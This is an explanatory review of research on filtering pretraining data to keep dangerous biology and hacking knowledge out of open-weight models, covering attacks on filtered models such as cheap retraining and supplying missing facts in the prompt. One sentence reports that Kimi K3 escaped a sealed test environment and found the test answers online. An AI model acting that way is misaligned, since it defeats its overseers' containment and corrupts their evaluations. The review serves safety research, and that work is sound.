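The filtered models were trained on 550 billion tokens. The retraining used 300 million, about 0.05% of that, in two passes through the same papers. The team reports that a run took about 17 hours on two GPUs (the processors used for training). That is 34 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 15,600 for training the original model. If such a GPU rents for $3 an hour, the attack cost about $100.

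The computing power needed for retraining doesn't protect a filtered model of this size. The authors accept this, writing that 300 million tokens "is not a very large amount" in absolute terms. Someone who can manage 100 steps of retraining can almost certainly manage thousands more at little extra cost. A safeguard that survives 10,000 steps and fails at 30,000 would therefore do little to stop someone who already has the right data.

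The filtered models were still behind after retraining with 0.05% of the original budget, so the test doesn't show that an attacker could restore the missing knowledge with that much. The experiment stopped before the gap closed, and closing it could take twice as much training or a hundred times as much.

The percentage also measures the wrong thing, because an attacker lacks text. The blocklist removed about 34 million documents from the pretraining corpus, most of them probably irrelevant, while the retraining set had about 24,000. Those 24,000 were unusually good because experts had picked them for exactly this subject. The researchers repeated the retraining with 80,000 documents that their filter had removed from the midtraining data, choosing those the classifier rated most relevant. With the same number of tokens, the expert-labelled papers raised scores more, especially on the fill-in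 test. An attacker who gathers text on roughly the right subject would therefore do worse than the main test suggests, although the researchers expect the difference to shrink for anyone who had all of the removed data.

The makers of the WMDP benchmarks reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and test questions. O'Brien and colleagues infer that a suitable retraining set could take tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert time, and that material on real weapons would be harder to assemble than a harmless stand-in. This is plausible, but the $200,000 is a loose guide because it paid for test questions as well as papers, covered subjects besides biology, and bought work to a research standard that an attacker might not need. O'Brien and colleagues also say that the relationship between the effort put into a dataset and its effect in retraining isn't well understood.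 They withheld the documents they had filtered out and redacted parts of the prompts used to select them, to avoid making an attacker's job easier.

The people whom filtering stops, then, are those who have the computing skills and lack the biology.

### When the prompt contains the answer

An attacker can also skip retraining and put the missing facts in the prompt. To test this, the team had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the labelled papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but easy for one who had just read the abstract. The team tested each model twice, without the abstracts (closed-book) and with the relevant abstract in the prompt (open-book).

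The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts and almost as well as the unfiltered model with them. EleutherAI compares the open-book test to a search tool that always returns the right page, with nothing misleading or contradictory. Real searches are messier, so the test is a best case for the attacker.

Filtering can't stop a model from using information in its prompt, because it removes facts about one subject but leaves the ability to read. Filtered models with circuit breaking failed to answer correctly even when the prompt contained the answer, because the added weights disrupted the models' processing of the prompt as readily as their recall of knowledge from training. On this evidence, the two methods seem to work well together, since filtering removes the knowledge and circuit breaking blocks its use.

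When the researchers retrained a model on the labelled papers and then gave it the abstracts, no defence held, including filtering combined with circuit breaking. The earlier results would predict this, since retraining disables the circuit breaker and the prompt supplies the information the filter removed. This is the study's most important negative result for open-weight releases, because an attacker who can either retrain the model or supply the missing information can usually do both.

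The paper gives one reason to be less worried. If a search tool can find the harmful information, a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model adds little. This argument holds for facts that someone can look up and understand. It is weaker when the difficulty lies in understanding a technical paper, and a test in which the answer is in the abstract doesn't show how much a model helps with that. O'Brien, the study's joint first author, has since written in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that he could have been even clearer about the risks his work on this subject demonstrated.

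### Facts and willingness

Filtering succeeded here, which seems to conflict with the finding by Maini and colleagues that models trained only on safe text can become slightly more willing to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that both results hold because one filter targets ability and the other targets willingness. A filter can catch the relatively few documents that contain a precise fact about a virus, but a model can try to comply without having seen any particular document.

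They tested the idea on two of the 1.7-billion-weight models from Maini and colleagues, one trained on ordinary data and one on filtered data, both with refusal training. A judge model rated how far each reply complied with a harmful request and how useful it was, on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is safer. With no attack, the filtered model scored 0.00 and the other 0.16. After retraining on harmful replies, the filtered model scored 0.56 and the other 0.55. When the prompt contained examples of harmful replies, the filtered model did worse, at 0.85 against 0.67.

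The results come from two small models and one set of requests, and the paper warns against assuming that they carry over to large models. Still, the pattern matches what the paper's explanation predicts, and it suggests that a developer who filters a corpus for toxic or generally harmful text can't expect the resistance to retraining that the biology filter showed.

### How far the result reaches

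The unfiltered baseline was a weak model. The team stopped training once it answered half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, and used the remaining computing budget for filtering experiments. On the robust version of the test it scored 43%, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a finished assistant only a little larger, scored 65%. Corrected for guessing, those scores are about a quarter and over half. A filter that works on a weak model may do less well on a larger one, which can learn more from each document the filter misses and can reason from the facts it has. Other developers have since filtered and tested larger models, which could show whether this happens.

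The researchers tuned their attacks as best they could, but they note that a test like theirs shows only that the worst case is at least as bad as what it finds, and that other attacks would probably get more out of their models. The filtered models resisted the retraining they tried for at least 10,000 steps, but a better attack might succeed in fewer. The results therefore give very little support to Casper's remark, in the University of Oxford press release, that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The filtered models' scores rose during the retraining, and the tests didn't measure dangerous capabilities.

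In the same study, the researchers expected that also teaching models false biology would work better than filtering alone, but the experiment failed. They had a language model rewrite the labelled papers with wrong information and mixed the results into midtraining. One set had errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other was close to nonsense. This slowed retraining slightly on the multiple-choice test, but it often raised the filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores. False biology can't teach correct answers, and the researchers suspect that text resembling biology taught the models to exploit patterns in the test. If so, part of a few points' rise during retraining on real papers may have the same cause, and small differences in WMDP-Bio scores deserve little weight in either direction.

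The study also covers only one subject, for which experts had already collected and labelled thousands of relevant papers. Without such a collection, a developer would have to decide which documents count as dangerous before building a filter. O'Brien and colleagues avoided that decision by using an existing benchmark as their target, and they point out that in practice the boundary falls within research that has both good and bad uses. The subject also has a fairly distinctive vocabulary, which is why a word list could find 98% of the relevant labelled papers. A hazard that people discuss in everyday language would be much harder to filter this way.

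## Filtering at larger scale and in biological sequence models

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on one subject and one fairly small model, so their results don't show whether it would work on a model like Kimi K2, which is about 145 times as large. A larger model may learn more from whatever the filter misses. But larger unfiltered models also learn more about the subject, so there is more for filtering to take away. Several groups have since tested filtering on other subjects and at a range of model sizes, including in models trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of text.

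### Anthropic's test on weapons knowledge

In August 2025, the same month as the biology study, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a similar test, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They wanted to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a wider subject than the biology study's. They had no labelled documents for checking a filter, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the company's models, write some. They used its answers to WMDP questions as harmful examples and its answers to ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions as harmless ones.

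The team compared several ways of finding harmful text, from a list of suspicious names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each document against written rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the written rules did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of harmful documents a filter catches with the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and 1 is perfect.) Running it over a whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the team used a much smaller model that they had trained on labelled examples, which scored 0.94.

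The F1 scores poorly predicted how filtering would affect the trained model. When the team added the Claude 3.5 Sonnet check as a second step after the small classifier, filtering no longer reduced the model's weapons knowledge and instead raised it slightly. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the full data and one on filtered data of the same size. The unfiltered model answered 33.7% of the WMDP questions correctly and the filtered one 30.8%. Guessing gets 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above guessing, the one-third reduction the team reports. Scores on general knowledge, ordinary chemistry and biology, prose and code didn't fall significantly. The maths results were noisier and moved in both directions as the filter became stricter.

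This effect is weaker than the biology filter's, and there was less to remove. The unfiltered model's score of 33.7% is lower than the score from always picking the longest option on WMDP's biology questions, so the model had probably learned little hazardous knowledge. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic chose a setting at which no harmless test score fell significantly, while O'Brien and colleagues accepted losing almost a tenth of their documents. Chen and colleagues describe their model only as medium-sized. They left retraining to future work, so their result shows what a filter does before anyone attacks the model.

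### Removing passages instead of documents

Both of these filters keep or discard whole documents. They therefore discard harmless text, such as an entire article on water-saving farms that mentions food poisoning in one sentence. They also let through short hazardous passages in documents that are mostly about something else, and a model can learn a surprising amount from short passages. GPT-2 learned some French from English pages because a few of them contained French phrases.

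Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. They couldn't train models large enough to test for dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated the internal features for medical subjects in an existing model, Gemma 2 9B. They used these labels to train a much smaller classifier, which marked every token in the corpus as medical or not.

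There are two ways to handle the marked tokens. With loss masking, the model still reads them, but training never adjusts the weights to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the model never sees it.

Rathi and Radford compared token and document filtering in models with 521 million parameters, using settings that removed between 3% and 50% of the text. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less. They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and estimated how much training computation an unfiltered model would need to match each filtered model at predicting medical text. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model would need about 1/30 of the computation used to train the document-filtered model, and less than 1/7,000 of that used to train the model with tokens removed.

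The 7,000 figure is based on prediction error on medical text, which token filtering acts on directly. The factor is also larger than the whole range of computation that the trained models cover, so it probably depends on extending a curve beyond them. Exam scores give a steadier comparison. The filtered 1.8-billion-weight models scored around chance on two medical exams and lost little in other subjects. In answers to open questions, they used medical words but rarely correctly, and one said that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

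Token filtering also made later refusal training easier. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer everything else. The token-filtered model declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The document-filtered model declined ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think the token-filtered model had the easy task of separating words it had trained on from words it hadn't. This benefit applies only if the developer plans to add post-training.

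The method depends on accurate labels. When the researchers flipped some labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold could make up for a poor classifier, especially in larger models, but it also lowered performance on everything else.

To test relearning, they trained each model further on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered one. They compared the filtered models with one treated with RMU, which scrambles a trained model's internal states on the unwanted subject. At 1.8 billion weights, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model to catch up, the loss-masked model 3 times as many, and the model with tokens removed 13 times as many. The advantage for document filtering is far smaller than the tenfold or greater advantage that O'Brien and colleagues claim over earlier safeguards.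 The two results don't contradict each other, because the subjects and safeguards differ, but the smaller one is a reason not to assume that filtering generally gives a tenfold advantage.

### How the effect changes with model size

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training data along with model size. Their filter removed cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language, but kept virology. As the models grew, the filtered ones fell further behind unfiltered models on the removed subjects and performed similarly on the rest. Rathi and Radford found the same pattern with medicine.

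Roland and colleagues suggest a reason why filtering affects larger models more. Most of what a small model learns from text about nuclear physics is how English sentences and scientific papers are written, which it can also learn from other text. A large model already knows those general patterns, so more of its further progress comes from learning nuclear physics itself, and a filtered model misses that part.

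A filtered model can gain knowledge as it grows even while the gap widens. Both studies compare it with an unfiltered model of the same size, which improves quickly. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the filtered models also got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but more slowly. Someone looking for help with a weapon cares about what the model can do, and a large filtered model could in principle know more than a small unfiltered one.

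Incomplete filtering is another worry. Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights after labelling only half of the training data, so about half of the unwanted documents stayed in. The filtered model did as well on the unwanted subjects as an unfiltered model trained with 85% as much computation. A careful filter would miss far fewer documents, but the result shows that a model can learn most of what a corpus could teach it about a subject without seeing every document on it.

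Their own method handled this better, with a figure of 60%. During pretraining, it sends most of the learning from each sensitive subject into a small add-on block of weights, which the developer can delete before publishing the model. With full labels, it came close to filtering at every size. A developer could use it to produce a full version for trusted users and a reduced version for the public from a single training run.

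The benefit of filtering has grown with model size so far, but Rathi and Radford warn that it could shrink in larger models. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through the filter, or from a few examples in its prompt. Rathi and Radford call for tests on models with more than 7 billion weights.

There is even less evidence on relearning. Roland and colleagues retrained their models on only about half a million tokens, compared with 305 million in the earlier biology study. Larger filtered models resisted this retraining better, but the researchers chose the amount to represent an attacker with limited resources, and they expect one with more resources to recover part of the ability. Rathi and Radford retrained their models until they returned to the baseline. Larger models needed less retraining relative to their pretraining computation,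 though this ratio fell more slowly for filtering than for RMU.

No published experiment has tested how much retraining closes the gap between matched filtered and unfiltered models at the size of today's largest open models. The largest pair tested this way had 6.9 billion weights each. Developers have filtered larger models, but without a matching unfiltered model it is hard to tell how much effect the filter had or how much of that effect retraining reversed.

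### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Outside language, developers have already published base models with filtering as the main safeguard. Anyone can download Evo 2, a genome language model, in versions with 1, 7 and 40 billion weights. It learned to predict the next base in about 9 trillion base pairs of DNA from all kinds of organisms, much as a text model learns to predict the next token. Biologists can use it to estimate the effect of a mutation or to write new sequences. Because it takes DNA as input rather than requests in English, refusal training has no obvious equivalent.

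Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus). Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, quote them as wanting to ensure that an openly shared model didn't spread the ability to manipulate and design viruses that cause human disease. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a 2026 commentary, the exclusion made Evo 2 worse both at modelling the sequences of human viruses and at making further predictions about them. The developers of ESM3-open, an open protein model, also left out viral sequences, along with sequences from an official list of dangerous agents and toxins.

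Black and colleagues tested whether additional training would undo the exclusion. They trained the 7-billion-weight Evo 2 further on the genomes of 110 harmful viruses that infect humans, and trained a control version on viruses that infect bacteria. They measured perplexity on 12 held-out viral genomes. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has at each step. Lower is better, and guessing gives about 4 because DNA has four bases.

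The median perplexity was 3.83 for the original model, 3.73 for the control and 3.55 for the model retrained on human viruses. The difference between the last two wasn't statistically significant. In a second test, the models had to pick out mutations with a certain effect in a virus that none of them had trained on. On a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, the original model and the control did no better than chance, the retrained model scored 0.59, and a tool built for the task scored 0.8.

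This is a small recovery, and it came from a small dataset. The researchers had also cut the model's maximum DNA input from a million bases to 4,096, which they think may have damaged the model. A larger effort might recover more. Someone who wanted that prediction would still do better with the existing specialised tool, but a retrained Evo 2 might be useful for many tasks the study didn't cover.

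Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, got a stronger result from the same model. Retraining Evo 2 on one group of viruses for under an hour of GPU time lowered its perplexity on held-out close relatives to its level on harmless sequences from its own training data. The gains carried over poorly to more distant relatives, and in one of two cases there was no significant gain even after much longer training.

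They also tested how well the model predicts the effects of mutations on viruses, scored by how closely its ranking agrees with laboratory measurements (0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Evo 2's score rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after about 29 GPU-hours of retraining. That is close to the score of ESM-2, a protein model whose developers hadn't excluded viruses. But ESM-2 is fairly weak on viral proteins, and 0.164 is still a low score.

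Evo 2 may have kept some of the ability despite the filtering. Wei and colleagues trained simple predictors on Evo 2's internal states, much as Laubrock did with language models. With no retraining of Evo 2, these predictors did about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. They learned from laboratory measurements, so part of their success may come from those measurements and not from Evo 2. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on a model's direct output to judge what a filter removed.

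### Protein models with and without viral data

Neither study had an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained their own pairs of filtered and unfiltered models. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, used the ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. ESM-2 learns by filling in hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. The widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the corpus, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11%.

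Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse on viral proteins, especially at larger sizes, and barely changed their performance on other proteins. Between the smallest and largest unfiltered models, the average score for viral proteins on the mutation test rose by 0.196. With filtering it rose by 0.071, about a third as much. For non-viral proteins, the score rose by 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it.

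Filtering affected viral families unevenly, which the average does not show. One family accounted for more than three-quarters of the damage to the largest model's sequence predictions, and on the mutation test it was the only family where the researchers could be confident that filtering had any effect. It was also the family the unfiltered models had learned best. Filtering can only remove what a model would otherwise have learned, and the unfiltered models had learned little about many viruses.

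In a model with 650 million weights, a wider filter that removed 42 times as many entries increased the intended damage to viral sequence predictions by only about 1.6 times.

The team then retrained the filtered models on the viral sequences it had removed. At every size, the filtered models caught up with the unfiltered ones on sequence prediction within 1.4 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of the tokens used in pretraining. They also recovered almost completely on the mutation test. The table shows the cost of catching up on sequence prediction at each size, for the widest filter and the same group of viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues give the dollar figure for the largest model, and the other two figures come from applying the same rate to their measurements of computation.

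| Weights | Cost of catching up |
|---|---|
| 150 million | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | about $15 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 |

Performance on some other groups of viral proteins recovered with much less retraining. Larger models improved faster with each retraining step, but they started further behind, and that gap outweighed the faster improvement.

Maiwald and colleagues say the cost could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but the table gives little reason to expect that soon. If the cost grows somewhat faster than the number of weights, as it does here, retraining a model 100 times the size of the largest one might cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Many groups could pay that much, though the estimate is a rough guess from three data points, each with a single training run.

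Retraining on permitted data also helped a little. When the team trained the largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its viral mutation score rose from 0.141 to 0.214. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and still scored 0.091 higher. This fits the worry that a model can partly fill a gap in its knowledge from related data.

### Why the two kinds of model differ

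In both language and protein models, filtering lowered the targeted ability and mostly spared the rest, and the gap grew with model size. After retraining, the protein models caught up completely, but the language models of O'Brien and colleagues did not. Some of that difference comes from the amount of retraining, since the protein models received up to about 1.4 billion tokens, more than four times as many as the language models. Maiwald and colleagues treat the language models' retraining as enough to reverse the filtering for less than $100, but that run ended before the models caught up.

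The attackers also used different training data. Maiwald and colleagues retrained their models on the sequences that the filter had removed, while the language models learned from a small set of papers chosen by experts. The two projects also measured different things. Retraining a protein model on viral sequences directly improves its predictions of viral sequences, while a language model has to use what it learned from papers to answer exam questions correctly.

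Results also differ on how relearning changes with scale. The amount of retraining needed, as a share of pretraining, fell with model size in Rathi and Radford's language models and rose in the protein models. Differences in study design may explain much of this. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, so the same amount of retraining became a smaller share of the total, while every protein model had the same pretraining budget.

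For anyone deciding whether to publish a model, the most important difference is how easily an attacker can get the filtered data. Most viral sequences are in public databases, so an attacker can download what the filter removed, and Maiwald and colleagues thought it reasonable to exclude the cost of finding them from their estimate. A good collection of text on biological weapons is much harder to assemble. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* therefore treats filtering of biological models as a way to slow or deter misuse, not block it.

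When Maiwald and colleagues filtered only some viral families out of the training data for sequence models, performance fell mostly on those families, and the models needed data from a family to become good at it. Wei and colleagues likewise found that the gains from retraining carried over poorly between distantly related viruses. Restricting access to the sequences of a few dangerous groups might therefore make a filter last longer, provided the restriction also covers their close relatives and the sequences aren't already widely available.

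## What filtering leaves in place: general skills and supplied information

Virology papers and viral genomes are good candidates for filtering because they contain facts that a model is unlikely to learn elsewhere. Many dangerous abilities depend more on general skills. Breaking into computer systems, for example, mostly requires being very good at programming, and a developer that wants to sell a coding model can't leave programming out of the training data.

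### Facts and skills

A hazard is fact-bound if an attacker mainly lacks specific, uncommon information, and skill-bound if the attacker mainly lacks a competence that people also use for ordinary work. A rare fact appears in few documents, and a model trained without them can only guess at it, but a model builds up a skill from millions of documents, none of which looks dangerous.

An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in other software to take control of it. Programmers write exploits the same way they debug, by reading unfamiliar code, working out how it behaves on unexpected input, writing and running a small test program, reading the error and trying again. If a filter removes security tutorials and accounts of past attacks, the model will lack some vocabulary and known tricks, but it will still be able to debug.

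Most hazardous tasks require both specialized facts and general skills. Work with dangerous viruses takes rare facts, but it also requires planning experiments and finding out why one failed, and WMDP-Bio measures neither of those skills. The success O'Brien and colleagues had with their biology filter was therefore in limiting factual knowledge. The Olmo 3 base model learned to write working instructions for cooking and home repair from ordinary text that no biology filter would remove, and that general ability carries over to subjects the filter did cover.

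Roland and colleagues did get the expected drop when they removed cybersecurity text, but their largest model had 5 billion weights and was probably far too small to write a serious exploit. O'Brien said in 2025 that he wanted to know whether a filter could remove knowledge of computer attacks without harming ordinary software engineering skills. He thought this would plausibly be difficult, though he had thought the same about biology before trying it.

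### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, from October 2026, describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, the company's 2.8-trillion-weight model from July. K3.1 Pro is large enough to write exploits. Moonshot used much more computation for post-training than it had for K3, including reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives the fullest account of the model's hacking ability. It rose steadily as Moonshot scaled up post-training, although Maier says nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related text scattered through the general midtraining data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability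 in new Kimi model* names the same two sources.

Neither account mentions the pretraining corpus, where O'Brien and colleagues did most of their filtering. If Moonshot didn't filter it, K3.1 Pro probably learned a good deal about computer security before the filtered stages began. Removing reinforcement learning tasks also doesn't affect a base model, because a base model comes before that stage. A developer that publishes a base model can leave security tasks out of its own post-training, but it can't control how downloaders post-train the model.

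Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, on 4 November, the deadline it had promised, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes the release of the finished model and mentions no base model, so Moonshot seems not to have published one this time, whereas in 2025 it published K2-Base beside the assistant. The licence lets people modify, fine-tune and redistribute K3.1 Pro, and Metro Libre lists special conditions only for large businesses.

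Few individuals could run it at home. For K3, which has the same number of weights, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends a system with 64 or more accelerators, the processors that run large models. But companies can rent such machines and host the model without Moonshot's monitoring.

### How much ability the filter removed

Moonshot measured the effect with its own test of exploit writing. According to Maier, the tasks use recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts at each task to make the program run code of the model's choosing (arbitrary code execution).

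Moonshot also ran the test on a version of K3.1 Pro trained without the removal, a comparison that companies rarely share with outsiders. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores of both versions and of two other open models. The last column is inferred from those scores, which are all consistent with a test of 21 tasks.

| Model | Tasks solved | Number solved, if there were 21 |
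|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

The test could also have had 42 tasks or some other multiple of 21, but a small number is likely. With 21 tasks, the model would have solved two fewer after the removal. The standard error of a score near 86% would be about 7.6 points, so two equally able models could easily differ by two tasks. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the removal had any effect. They are also weak evidence that the effect was small, because both versions solved most of the tasks and a harder test might separate them more clearly.

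The improvement from K3 to K3.1 Pro is too large to be due to chance. After the extra training, the unfiltered version solved 12 more tasks than K3, and removing the security data reduced that gain to ten. The remaining gain presumably came from general coding practice, security text that the filter missed, or text that K3 had already learned in pretraining.

In a statement quoted by The Indian Express, Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". As evidence, it says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Moonshot also says that filtering put K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's open model, which the unfiltered version would have beaten.

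Moonshot's standard loosens whenever a closed model improves. Because it compares only ability, it would let anyone download an ability without monitoring three months after a company offers it through a monitored service. Moonshot reasonably argues that open models help defenders, including people who maintain old software that rarely gets a security review. The scores don't show how those benefits compare with the risk, and O'Brien, who supports filtering research, thought the effect on Moonshot's private test looked weak.

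The Indian Express noted at the announcement that nobody had independently verified the results. Outside groups could test the hosted model for twelve days before the weights came out, and they can now test the weights. But no independent test of the model's hacking ability seems to have appeared by early November, and TechNode's report on the release mentions none.

### What outsiders found in Kimi K3

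Outside testers evaluated K3 sooner. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026, and a week later, before the weights were due, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The assessment, updated in August, describes two tests.

ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and gives credit for intermediate steps towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% of GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open model at such tasks. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. K3 never reached arbitrary code execution, while the strongest models reached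 it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

The 32% and the 33.3% that Moonshot reports for K3 measure different things, so the first does not confirm the second. Moonshot's test counts only complete exploits, and K3 produced them for a third of Moonshot's tasks but for none of the institutes'. The tests also used different software, and Moonshot's included a hint. Because K3's rate of complete exploits differed so much between the two tests, an 81% score from Moonshot gives little idea of how K3.1 Pro would do on ExploitBench.

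The other test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the strongest American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. They also list ways the simulation is easier than a real network, including that it has no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

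K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards turned off to measure their maximum ability, while the public versions have them on. K3 was less capable, but users didn't have to bypass any safeguards to use the abilities it had.

In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular, a company that tests models on computer attacks, examined how K3 improved on earlier open models. The company credits K3 with keeping track of where it was in a long attack, reading its tools' output correctly and recovering when an approach failed. A model learns all of these skills from any long programming job. According to Irregular, K3's remaining weakness was that some runs showed relevant skill but didn't produce a confirmed result.

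K3's results, however, are evidence that hacking ability is partly specialised, and filtering can reach the specialised part. K3's general coding results were close to the best in the world by Moonshot's account, but its hacking results were well behind. That gap would be hard to explain if hacking were only programming skill. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's training data lacked something, and links this to an accusation by the US science adviser Michael Kratsios that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's models, which means training on their answers. A model trained this way would learn little about hacking if the other model declined such requests. This explanation for the gap is the outlet's conjecture, and the accusation is disputed between two governments.

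K3.1 Pro is evidence that the specialised part may be smaller than K3's results suggested. Its additional training left out the security tasks, yet the share of Moonshot's exploit tasks solved rose from a third to four-fifths within about three months.

### Looking up what the model lacks

Filtering is also weak against hazards that depend on specific facts, because a missing fact can come from outside the model, as it did when O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant abstract in the prompt. They argued in 2025 that a person whose search tool can find the fact doesn't need the model.

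That reply works only if the model supplies information but doesn't do the work that comes after the search.

O'Brien abandoned this reply in autumn 2026. He wrote that he had put too much weight on the chatbots of summer 2025, which didn't clearly help an attacker who already had the relevant data. By 2026 he was running a group of AI agents day and night to automate his experiments. He can code and could have done the work himself, but he still found the help tremendous. Someone planning an attack could gain in the same way, even if they already had all the facts they needed.

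In an example from astrophysics, Moonshot AI reports that its K3 model read and cross-checked more than 20 papers, found inconsistencies in their published formulas and wrote over 3,000 lines of code to reproduce a known result. This took about two hours, while Moonshot would expect an experienced researcher to need one to two weeks. The company chose the example to showcase the model, so it is probably one of the better runs. Even so, a person with only a search engine could find the papers but would still have to cross-check them and write the code.

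K3 can also work with up to a million tokens of supplied text at once, while the models in the biology study had only one abstract to read. The expert-labelled papers that O'Brien and colleagues used for retraining averaged about 6,200 tokens, so K3 could hold around 160 of them. An attacker would still have to find good papers, though an agent can do some of the searching. Constantin reports that in August K3 escaped from a sealed-off test environment and found the test answers online.

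O'Brien's evidence for the change is his own experience as an expert using a hosted Claude model for machine learning. It doesn't measure how much an agent would help a novice, or how much a filtered open model would help anyone. The type of hazard also matters. An agent can carry out every step of a computer attack, but a person has to do the laboratory work with a virus, however well the agent plans it. The old reply has therefore weakened more for hacking than for biology, though an agent that reads the literature and diagnoses failed experiments could help a good deal with biology too.

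O'Brien concludes that filtering alone is insufficient for open weights. He wants a safeguard that also stops a model from reasoning about a hazardous subject when it is given the information. Circuit breaking did this in the biology study until retraining disabled it. O'Brien thinks the problem needs new science, not just known methods at larger scale, and he urges developers of open models to fund that research now. At least one reader doubted that many companies treat filtering as a complete solution. Another argued that companies which advertise filtering tend to release poor models anyway. O'Brien replied to the second that K3.1 Pro is hard to dismiss, and that the headlines about Moonshot's curb on hacking left out how modest the effect was.

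### Working out what the filter removed

A model might also derive missing knowledge without any outside source. An early reader of the biology study objected to O'Brien that a filtered model may fail when asked for a dangerous thing by name, but still work it out from ordinary science when someone describes the desired effect. A developer can't close this gap by removing the reasoning ability and the science, because they are what make the model useful. Another reader concluded that a model can't be very intelligent if it is easy to keep ignorant.

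The best experimental support comes from Li and colleagues, whose tiny models inferred many of the statements deleted from their artificial world. The deleted facts followed from the remaining ones by design, so the experiment shows that a model can derive what a filter removed, but gives little indication of how often this would happen in real science. Maiwald and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in protein models, where training on measurements of non-viral proteins recovered some of the lost ability on viral ones.

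In every study that compared model sizes, the gap between filtered and unfiltered language models widened with size, which is evidence against the objection. If larger models were filling in what the filter removed, the gap should at some point start to close. But the largest model in those comparisons had 5 billion weights, and none had gone through the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length, so the studies didn't include the kind of model the objection is about, one that can reason well.

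The biology study had a similar limit. It tested base models with 6.9 billion parameters on direct, exam-style questions. Such models would probably be poor at a long derivation, and the test did not let them attempt one. The reader who raised the objection conceded that language models had been bad at this kind of innovation so far, but expected later ones to be better.

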